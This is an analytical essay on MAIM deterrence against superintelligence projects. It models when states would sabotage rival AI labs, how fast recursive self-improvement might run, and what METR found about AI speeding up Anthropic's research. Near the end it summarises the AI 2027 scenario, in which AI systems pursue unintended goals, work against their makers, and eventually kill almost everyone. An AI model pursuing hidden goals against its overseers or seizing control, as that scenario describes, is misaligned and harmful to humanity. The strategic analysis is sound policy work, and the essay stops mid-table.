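The fifth condition requires the target to believe that its rival would attack. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this condition holds, mainly because the target can deter an attack with its own threats. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that possibility if it hacked an American datacenter to stop a superintelligence project, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could encourage this choice by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its AI sites and concealing its projects' progress. They call this risky but not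 obviously riskier than an uncoordinated version of MAIM.

If American policy deters cyberattacks as effectively as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, it also helps protect American datacenters from the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Wildeford and Delaney that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. This is convincing for covert attacks. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, observes in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state cannot easily punish an attack it cannot trace, and many attacks on AI projects could stay covert. A saboteur who expects to remain anonymous has less to fear from American nuclear doctrine. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A warning has no effect if the rival takes it for a software fault or blames someone else, so a state that wants to send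 one has to accept some risk of retaliation.

A government would also have to be convinced that the danger justified the risk. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war for fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they give reasons why this might not happen with AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing starting a war against a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think war would be more likely if a rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves very quickly, and they recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China will come to expect disempowerment by an American superintelligence. This estimate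 is his own judgment and doesn't cover whether China would then attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they think governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war once they understand the stakes. This may well happen, but MAIM depends on it happening before the dangerous project starts. Both governments also have to come to this view, since a government that considers its own project legitimate will not expect anyone to bomb it.

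MIRI finds the seventh condition the hardest to judge. Leaders who dislike risk might give up a project that was likely to fail, even if the possible gain was enormous. But fear of losing the race could make them accept risks they would normally refuse, and governments may let private companies continue because stepping in would feel like surrender. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that fear of an AI disaster may not restrain leaders either. In its model, the prize needed to make a state deploy AGI does not depend on how bad a disaster would be, because the state's rival will deploy anyway and waiting does not make a disaster less likely.

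### Visible and hidden investment

Rehman and colleagues worried that a state with poor intelligence about its rival's progress might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. Models of preventive war largely support them on this point, since the states in these models attack one another without a doctrine like MAIM.

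In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model a shift in power as the result of a deliberate military investment, such as a nuclear program, that a state can decide not to make. This changes one assumption of an older view, which held that large and rapid shifts in power were enough to cause preventive war. On that view, if one country's economy is growing much faster than another's, the declining country may prefer to fight while it still can. In Debs and Monteiro's model, there is no war if the rival can see the investment perfectly. The state considering the investment knows that its rival would attack before the weapon was ready, so it doesn't invest, and the rival has no reason to attack.

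This is the best theoretical support for MAIM, and it depends on transparency. When a state can invest in secret, it may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a weapon exists. Neither side can rely on the other's restraint. If the rival never attacked, the state would gain by investing in secret, and if the state never invested in secret, the rival would have no reason to attack.

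AI only partly fits the assumption of a deliberate military investment. A state can decide whether to allow a recursion, but much of the progress that leads to one comes from companies serving ordinary customers. To that extent, an AI lead resembles economic growth, the older cause of preventive war, and a state cannot easily give it up to reassure a rival.

### The choice between waiting and striking

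A simple calculation shows how visibility affects whether a state attacks a rival it suspects of being close to superintelligence. Let *p* be the probability that the rival has a dangerous project, *C* the cost of attacking it, and *L* the loss if the project succeeds. If the state waits, it has a chance *v* of seeing a dangerous project in time to attack. Assume for the moment that every attack works and costs the same now or later.

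If the state strikes now, it pays *C* whether or not the project exists. If it waits and there is no project, it pays nothing. If it waits and there is one, it pays *C* when it sees the project in time and *L* when it does not. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p*[*vC* + (1 − *v*)*L*], and striking now is cheaper whenever

*p* > *C* / [*vC* + (1 − *v*)*L*].

The table gives this threshold for two values of the loss.

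| Chance of seeing the project in time | Strike above this suspicion if the loss is 10 times the cost of attack | Strike above this suspicion if the loss is 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 90% | 53% | 9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 100% | never | never |

A state that is sure of seeing a rival's dangerous project in time never gains by striking first. If it has only an even chance of seeing the project in time, and missing it would be ten times as bad for the state as attacking, the state should strike once its suspicion that the project exists passes 18%. At that level of suspicion, 82% of attacks would hit a rival with no dangerous project. When the stakes are larger, a state needs much better visibility for waiting to be the better choice. If missing the project would be a hundred times as bad as attacking, a state that would catch nine projects in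 ten should still strike at a suspicion of 9%.

The threshold is higher if attacks can fail. If the loss is ten times the cost, visibility is 50% and an attack works only half the time, the threshold rises from 18% to 33%, because an attack that may fail is less worth the risk. MAIM's advice to leave AI projects easy to damage has the opposite effect. The advice strengthens the threat against projects that rivals can see, but it also means that rivals who see poorly would attack on less evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that the race creates the danger, but this advice could add to it.

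Even a state that can see its rival's progress clearly may do better to attack early if attacks become less effective over time. Suppose the state is certain to notice when the rival's recursion begins. An attack today would work 80% of the time, but one made after recursion began would work only 40% of the time, because the rival's AI would be helping to defend it. If losing to the rival would be ten times as bad as carrying out an attack, attacking now is better than waiting once the state thinks the chance that the rival will begin recursion is above 20%.

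The calculation treats the loss as known, but real governments would have to guess it. Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from what leaders believe about it, and thinks stability depends on their beliefs. In the same collection, James Fearon doubts the prospects for a disarming first strike, partly because nobody could test one in advance. If he is right, the true loss may be far smaller than a decisive advantage would suggest, but a government that believed otherwise would still act on the higher figure.

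### Suspicion that grows when nothing is heard

A government's suspicion also changes over time. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that sees only part of the progress of another's nuclear program. Unless the two reach a deal, the watching state generally waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Because the program advances at random times and the watching state learns of its progress at random times, the result can be a surprise bomb, a crisis over a suspected one, or a war against a program that was not yet close to producing one.

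The mathematical appendix by Bas and Coe explains how a lack of news can lead to war. The program has an early stage and an advanced stage, and the watching state occasionally learns which stage it has reached. News that the program is still at the early stage resets the state's suspicion to zero. Each month without news after that gives the program more time to have advanced unseen, so waiting becomes steadily less attractive. If a silence of some length would lead the state to attack, so would any longer silence.

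To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose an AI project has a 10% chance each month of moving from ordinary research into a secret recursion, and a recursion has a 5% chance each month of producing superintelligence. If no superintelligence has appeared, the formula in the appendix gives a 25% probability of a secret recursion after three months without news, 42% after six and 63% after twelve. Under the thresholds in the middle column of the table, a state with a 50% chance of seeing the project in time would strike in the third month, while a state with a 90% chance would wait until the ninth.

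A faster recursion makes both surprise and mistaken attack more likely. If a recursion has a 30% chance of success each month, the probability that one is under way never rises above 26%, because a recursion soon finishes once it begins. A state with a suspicion threshold of 53% would then never attack on suspicion alone, and would probably be taken by surprise. But the state would also be less likely to notice such a fast recursion. If its chance of noticing fell to 50%, its threshold would drop to 18%, and it would attack in the fifth month.

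In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The model partly supports Kreps on transparency, since each reassuring report in the model brings suspicion back to zero, but it supports her less on speed.

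Bas and Coe's model also gives MAIM's proposers a reason to worry that deterrence may fail. Without a deal, the state with the nuclear program keeps investing at every opportunity, despite knowing that its rival may attack, because it might finish before an attack comes. The state in Debs and Monteiro's model holds back because its investment is certain to be seen. When visibility is imperfect, the threat of attack can cause wars without stopping the program.

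### What better monitoring can change

Two models published in 2026 apply similar reasoning to agreements on AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leading and a following government each decide whether to pause their AI program or advance until the next review date. Both prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so a pause collapses without monitoring. The leader can propose a common level of monitoring, which the follower accepts or refuses. Enough monitoring makes cheating unattractive because the other government can respond before the cheater breaks out. The model probably understates how much monitoring is enough, because it leaves out the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime and the lower weight governments give to distant penalties.

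*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) focuses on the lag before a rival notices that the other side has abandoned an agreed slower pace. Until then, the cheat runs at full speed while the rival holds back. This head start enters the cheat's payoff as *e* raised to the power *β*(1 − *g*)*L*, where *L* is the lag, *g* is the agreed pace as a fraction of full speed, and *β* measures how much the rival's progress hurts the cheat. Doubling the lag squares this factor, so the harm to the rival grows quickly as detection slows. A shorter lag makes restraint easier to sustain, and developers could shorten it by publishing what their models can do before releasing them. However, both sides can still end up racing at any lag, because neither gains by slowing down alone. In this model, cheating is punished by a renewed race rather than sabotage, so the model shows why early detection matters but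 does not test whether threats of attack would work.

Bas and Coe find that policies meant to prevent proliferation by slowing a nuclear program or monitoring it more closely may instead encourage it. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of their article, includes sabotage among these policies. In the simplest version of the model, the watching state goes to war at once if a program is likely to succeed soon. If sabotage makes success less likely in any one month, the state may prefer to tolerate the program, which then continues until it succeeds. Applied to AI, this means that covert tampering might give the rival doing it more time to act but make it less willing to act.

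Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to agreements with verification. Bas and Coe have also modeled when states can agree to stop a nuclear program, and found that deals are most likely either early, while the program is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes it is close to success. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, while an early one is backed only by sanctions, but the late deal must also offer the state more. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and continue its program. If AI rivals behave similarly, the threat of sabotage could bring them to an agreement, but only after one of them had come close to the point that MAIM is supposed to keep everyone away from.

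### Making it safer to wait

A state that fears a preventive attack can try to make the attack less tempting. Mueller groups the options as protecting AI facilities so that attacks fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering transparency or shared technology so that the rival has more to lose. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favors making the AI ecosystem resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

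In the calculation above, a state that could withstand a rival's superintelligence would expect a smaller loss from it, so it could hold off attacking even with weaker intelligence about the rival. A state whose datacenters could survive sabotage would give its rivals less reason to try it. Both changes make a mistaken attack less likely, but MAIM's proposers advise against hardening datacenters in this way.

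## How a lead of months becomes a large gap, and how long a rival has

A rival's chance of seeing a dangerous project in time depends partly on how long the project stays dangerous but unfinished, and on how far the leader pulls ahead in that time. The simple arithmetic below connects the two, using numbers that are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### How the gap grows

Suppose the leader has a time lead of *L* months and starts a recursion with speed multiplier *s*, while the follower continues at the ordinary pace. The capability gap grows by *s* − 1 months every month, so after *t* months, for *t* up to *L*, it is

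*L* + (*s* − 1)*t*

months of ordinary progress. It stops growing at *sL* if the follower starts an equally fast recursion on reaching the leader's starting level, after *L* months. With a three-month lead and a multiplier of ten, the gap is 12 months after one month, 21 after two and 30 after three.

Suppose superintelligence lies *P* months of ordinary progress beyond the leader's starting level. The leader reaches it after *P*/*s* months. The table uses a three-month lead and a *P* of 120 months, or ten years of ordinary progress.

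| Speed multiplier | Gap when the follower can start its own recursion | Time from the leader's start to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10 | 30 months | 12 months |
| 40 | 120 months | 3 months |
| 100 | The leader has already finished | About 5 weeks |

The follower can start its own recursion before the leader finishes only if *sL* is less than *P*. That requires a multiplier below 40 for a three-month lead, or below ten for a one-year lead. Above that limit, a rival cannot respond by racing, so of the two responses only sabotage is left.

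### How long a rival has

The response window is shorter than *P*/*s*. If the first observable sign appears after *h* months, and sabotage stops working after *D* months' worth of progress at the ordinary pace, the rival has *D*/*s* − *h* months to detect the recursion, decide what to do and carry out the attack.

For example, suppose sabotage stops working after 90 months' worth of progress and the first sign appears after two months. At ten times the ordinary pace, a rival has a window of seven months between the first sign and the point where sabotage stops working. A government that needs three months to detect the recursion, two to decide and one to attack would finish with a month to spare. At twenty times the ordinary pace, the window is two and a half months, and the same government would be three and a half months too late. Doubling the speed cuts the window by almost two-thirds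 because the first sign still takes two months to appear. This government could stop a recursion running at up to about eleven times the ordinary pace.

A government could shorten the last two steps by breaking into the leader's networks early and deciding in advance what would justify an attack. It has less control over detection, which depends on what the project reveals.

### What a halt would achieve

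Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, and an attack halts it *t* months into its recursion, where *t* is at most *L*, but leaves its models intact. The follower needs another *L* − *t* months at the ordinary pace to reach the level where the leader's recursion began. If it then starts an equally fast recursion, it needs *t* more months to match the progress the leader made before the halt. The follower therefore catches up in *L* months, so a three-month halt cancels a three-month lead no matter when the attack comes in the first three months of the leader's recursion.

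A follower that chooses not to run a recursion has to close the whole gap at the ordinary pace. If the attack comes two months into a tenfold recursion, the halt has to last 21 months for the follower to catch up. Repeated short interruptions would not be enough, because each month the leader runs the recursion adds nine months to the gap and each idle month removes only one. To keep the gap from growing, saboteurs would have to keep the recursion idle nine months out of every ten.

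This is awkward for MAIM, whose red line is the recursion. A state that respects that line has to hold its rival back for years, while one that plans to cross it needs a delay of only a few months. Sabotage is therefore most useful to a state that plans to race, so the victim may see an attack as an attempt to overtake it rather than to enforce a limit. An attack just as the recursion begins avoids this problem, because the gap is still *L* and a halt of *L* months is enough for either state. Destroying the leader's models along with its progress would also avoid it, but developers keep saved versions, as MIRI pointed out.

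### What a constant multiplier leaves out

The speed of a real recursion would probably change over time. Suppose the multiplier starts at two and doubles every three months. The leader then reaches superintelligence in just under twelve months, about as soon as with a constant multiplier of ten. But after six months it has made only 26 months' worth of progress, compared with 60 under the constant multiplier. A rival would see a less alarming start and then have less time once the speed became obvious. The gap would also keep growing after the follower started the same process, because the leader's multiplier would always be higher. If the follower started three months later, it would be about 64 months' worth of progress behind when the leader finished.

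The recursion could also stall. Suppose it runs at ten times the ordinary pace until it has produced two years' worth of progress, and then falls back to the ordinary pace. A leader that began three months ahead would be almost 25 months ahead after ten weeks. If the follower went through the same burst when it reached the same point, the gap would be back to three months before the end of the sixth month. A rival that knew this would happen might do better to wait, provided the leader could not do lasting harm in the meantime. But during those ten weeks, the rival could not tell a recursion that was about to stall from one that was not.

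The formula also assumes that both sides' recursions run equally fast. A follower with fewer chips might manage only half the leader's speed. If the leader's multiplier were ten and the follower's five, the gap would grow by five months every month even after the follower had started its own recursion. A halt two months into the leader's recursion would have to last five months instead of three for the follower to catch up.

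Leaks help the follower. A stolen method could speed up the follower's progress for much longer than a stolen model, which soon goes out of date during a fast recursion. If the follower learned how to start a recursion before reaching the leader's starting level on its own, the gap would never get as large as *sL*.

### Whether a recursion would take weeks or years

MAIM's proposers have consistently given estimates that leave time for sabotage. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks wrote that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja later widened the estimate to a range of months to years, compared with Abecassis's figure of days to weeks.

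These estimates depend on how fast the recursion runs and how much progress it has to make. If superintelligence is ten years of ordinary progress away, a recursion that takes a year must run at ten times the ordinary rate, and one that takes two weeks must run at about 260 times that rate. At ten times the ordinary rate, two weeks is enough only if superintelligence is less than five months of ordinary progress away. Abecassis's estimate therefore requires a very fast recursion, a very short distance to superintelligence, or some combination of the two. This is possible, but it requires stronger assumptions than a recursion of several months does.

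Doubling the overall rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling the amount of research work. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine ten thousand AI researchers doing as much work as a million people, but they assume only a tenfold increase in overall speed. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* why the speedup is so much smaller. Progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI researchers do not directly increase. People find the easiest ideas first, and all experiments share the same limited supply of chips.

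How far a recursion could go before it ran out of improvements is even less certain. Forethought, a research organization, tried to estimate this for a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which progress comes from better algorithms rather than more chips. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) uses repeated random simulations, which need a figure for the ultimate limits of software efficiency. To get one, the researchers asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the answers. In a reply to readers, one author called these estimates especially speculative. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulations allowed for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more probable.

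### Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

A multiplier of ten is an assumption about the result of recursive self-improvement. Economists have tried to work out whether that process would keep going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

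AI research could be fully automated without progress accelerating. If new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, progress will slow even in a laboratory with no human researchers. A state could therefore cross MAIM's red line of full automation and gain rather little. Acceleration could also begin while people still did some of the work, in which case that red line would come too late.

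Cunningham and colleagues describe the feedback loop as three links, each of which measures how strongly one thing responds to another:

1. More research effort improves algorithms, so that developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability.
2. Better algorithms make AI more capable.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

The strength of the loop is the product of the three responses. If the product is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is below one, the effect of each improvement dies away.

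The first response is roughly one, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been growing about threefold a year. For the second, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points, a response of 6.5 in the units of their formula. The third response would then have to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

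Nobody has measured this response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point may be lower.

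They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not yet under way but could begin soon. The margin is thinner than it looks because the 9% is an average and they believe the return has been rising. If it had risen steadily from zero, the most recent point would be worth about 17%, already above the threshold. But if the true productivity gain were twofold, that point would be worth only about 9%.

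The threshold could also change. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues review, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if everything else stayed the same. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is useful for working out what companies need to measure, but it is too uncertain for a government to use to estimate how long it has.

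### What could hold a recursion back

Computing power is the most important possible bottleneck for MAIM. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Ten times as many AI researchers would not make those experiments run ten times faster. Evidence also suggests that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly at large scale, so a developer may need more chips to benefit fully from better algorithms. If computing power is a bottleneck in this way, a recursion would still need large datacenters that rivals could attack. Otherwise, it would probably be faster and harder to sabotage.

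Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two tasks that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them by 90%, the total falls by only 45%. Even if that task needed no computing power, the total would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven improvement to produce "growth spurts", which end when the less improved task becomes the bottleneck.

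Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI could improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and software, and much more slowly at other things. So 30 months of progress in writing code need not mean 30 months of progress in finding submarines, and a leader might gain a large advantage in cyberattacks but still be far from a decisive one. But a rival that could see only the leader's rapid progress in software might not be able to tell whether its progress was narrow or broad. They also accept that narrow progress could lead to discoveries with much broader effects.

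*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why speed is a poor guide to whether self-improvement will sustain itself. It defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one and fade if it is below one. If two projects with reproduction numbers of 0.8 and 1.1 each start with an improvement worth one unit, then after three cycles the first has gained 2.4 units in total and the second 3.3, so they still look fairly similar. But the first can never gain more than five units from that improvement, while the second has no such limit.

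A project can therefore become self-amplifying before its acceleration is visible, in which case a rival loses part of its response window without knowing it. A project that isn't self-amplifying can also progress very quickly, so a rival may attack a project that would have slowed down anyway.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research now

Until recently, most evidence about the present speed came from the companies' own judgments. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its latest model could not easily replace even its entry-level researchers. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Anthropic's models had outgrown most of the company's tests of autonomy. In July Anthropic wrote that its newer Claude Opus 5 was still "not close to substituting" for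 its researchers and engineers, and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

Anthropic sets that threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it again said it did not believe its models had reached this point, and it invited METR to check. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the result, which METR published in November 2026 after eleven weeks with the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had test scores for all the company's models, including three better than anything the public had seen, and the trend in those scores became about twice as steep around October 2025.

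METR ruled out increased computing power in training as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, gives the central estimate more exactly as 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the additional speed, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. That is slightly below Anthropic's threshold, so METR's best guess does not clearly contradict the company's denial, although the upper part of METR's range does.

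The 80% figure calls for caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position gains if investors believe its progress is accelerating. But crossing the threshold would also commit Anthropic to costly security and monitoring measures, so it had incentives in both directions.

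These results are compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues but not independent of it, because Cunningham works at METR. A trend that steepens once and then stays straight shows faster progress, but not the continued steepening that a self-sustaining acceleration would produce. A multiplier of 1.9 is also far below the ten in "Superintelligence Strategy". At 1.9, a three-month lead would become a gap of less than six months, and ten years of ordinary progress would still take more than five years.

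But even a twofold increase came sooner than many forecasters would have expected. In an August 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. METR's 2026 result uses a different measure and falls short of a tripling, but its upper estimate reaches a tripling more than two years before the 2029 date in the forecasts.

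OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement from a fairly low level. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The company still describes people as central to its research. An AI that fails at most tasks longer than half a working day could not carry out a recursion by itself, although at this rate of improvement this may soon change.

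METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. It also found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles that would slow progress over the following year. The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published at the end of November 2026 is more cautious and says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

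METR's investigation also gives a rough idea of how long detection can take. The acceleration seems to have begun around October 2025, and METR reported it thirteen months later, with the company's cooperation. An intelligence agency that watched continuously might notice sooner, since METR started looking only in August 2026, but it would not have that cooperation. If the leader moved at twice the ordinary pace, a thirteen-month delay would put a rival about a year's worth of progress further behind. If recursion made progress ten times faster and there were ten years of ordinary progress to cover, the leader would finish in twelve months, a month before the rival found out.

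## What scenarios and exercises show

Whether a rival stops a recursion depends on how fast the recursion runs and on what the rival's leaders know and dare to do. Formulas leave out the leaders, but scenario writers have to decide what each government does from month to month, and in exercises the players decide.

### How much lead is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, nine months before "Superintelligence Strategy". The American national security publication Lawfare quotes his claim that reaching superintelligence first would give the United States or China "a decisive economic and military advantage". According to AI Law Wiki's summary of the essay, he thinks a lead of even months could be overwhelming.

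A course guide from Aalborg University notes that the essay illustrates this with the Gulf War. In 1991 the American-led coalition had weapons many years more advanced than most of Iraq's, so the comparison works only if AI can produce many years of progress within a lead of months. By the arithmetic above, a three-month lead becomes a ten-year gap only if the recursion makes progress forty times faster than usual. Aschenbrenner expects rapid progress, with about a year between AGI and superintelligence, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

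He also expects espionage to wipe out the American lead unless security improves greatly. In chapter summaries reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the leading laboratories are handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He proposes securing the laboratories against foreign states.

MAIM relies on the same spies to watch the leader and, if necessary, sabotage it. If the United States took Aschenbrenner's advice, it would lengthen its lead and make that lead harder to see. In the models of preventive war described earlier, a rival in that position has more reason to attack on suspicion. Barnett and Scher base their scenario of an American national AI project partly on Aschenbrenner's. They rate the danger of war in that scenario as high, the same rating they give to a standoff based on sabotage.

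### A race told month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published a month after "Superintelligence Strategy", gives the most detailed account of how a rival might respond. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who works on AI forecasts, and Scott Alexander is a blogger. The scenario follows two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. It splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee overseeing OpenBrain votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. In one ending the committee votes to continue, and in the other it votes to slow down.

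In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027. AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress to 1.5 times its ordinary rate in early 2026, three times in January 2027, ten times in June, 25 times in August and 50 times in September. The scenario counts algorithms as about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so Kokotajlo and colleagues put the overall acceleration in June at about fivefold. The same calculation gives about thirteenfold for August, a little above the tenfold figure in "Superintelligence Strategy".

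A shrinking time lead can hide a growing capability gap. In mid-2026, DeepCent is six months behind, which amounts to about nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In August 2027 it is two months behind, but those two months amount to between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress. Measured this way, the gap has at least doubled, even though the time lag has fallen by two-thirds.

### What each government knows

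For most of the story, China knows more about OpenBrain than America's allies do. OpenBrain finishes a model called Agent-2 in January 2027 and keeps it secret. The only outsiders who know what it can do are a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies. The British government is still uninformed in May. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment.

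In February, Chinese leaders recognize Agent-2's importance and order its theft. Their agents use an insider's access to copy the model in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. OpenBrain's monitoring software detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. China had considered waiting for a better model, because it expected to get away with such a theft perhaps only once. Barnett and Scher warn that states could run out of methods of sabotage in the same way.

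In the scenario, one spy keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing until American wiretaps expose him in August 2027. By then China knows the design of the next model, Agent-3, and the plans for Agent-4. American officials believe that DeepCent is two months behind, but the scenario doesn't explain how they reached this estimate.

In the scenario, the White House has far better access to OpenBrain than Beijing has, but still takes about six months to grasp what is happening. OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2 in February. They don't start to take seriously the idea that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence until August, when research is running at 25 times its ordinary pace. While AI only doubled or tripled the speed of research, it was easy to think of it as a good assistant. A rival government with worse information could easily take as long.

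### Sabotage in the scenario

The United States tries sabotage first, in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2. The President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, but China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power into a single zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, cut the zone's outside connections and divided up its internal networks. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

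By August both governments are considering military action. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese datacenters. Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. Chinese diplomats also propose arms control, without success, and neither side attacks.

In the ending where OpenBrain carries on, *AI 2027* puts DeepCent three months behind OpenBrain in November 2027. China's leader believes that advanced AI could let the United States overthrow his government, and his experts have convinced him that the AI systems may be dangerous in themselves. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he continues the race. By this point the AI systems in both countries have goals that their makers did not intend. The systems eventually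 arrange a peace that serves those goals, and in 2030 the AI that enforces it kills almost everyone.

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect model and builds a more transparent one, losing its lead by December 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a "cyberwarfare deadlock", in which each side hacks the other with partial success. American attacks slow DeepCent by about 25%, including the time it spends checking its data for tampering, and by February 2028 the slowdown reaches 40%. Even then, a project that had been running at ten times the ordinary pace would still run at six times the ordinary pace.

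OpenBrain loses less time to Chinese attacks because it has more computing power. The American government has closed its domestic competitors' projects and sold OpenBrain most of their chips, giving it five times DeepCent's computing power. Sabotage in this ending therefore mostly helps the United States rebuild its lead. Under MAIM, by contrast, weaker states are expected to use sabotage to hold back the strongest.

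The same ending contains a threat much like the one MAIM relies on. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one, a point where Kokotajlo and colleagues cite "Superintelligence Strategy". OpenBrain's AI advises the President that racing for victory could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one, and that China is already making vague threats. He chooses to race anyway, thinking that China might not fight and that the two countries could probably reach a deal before a war went nuclear. In July 2028 they agree on a treaty to replace both countries' chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI that enforces the treaty.

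### Where the scenarios part from MAIM

| Source | Time lead | Speed | What the rival knows | The rival's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose it | No figure, but assumed to be modest | Ten times the ordinary pace | Enough to recognize a recursion, through satellites, spies and perhaps inspections | Threats, then sabotage of increasing severity | States hold back, or their projects fail |
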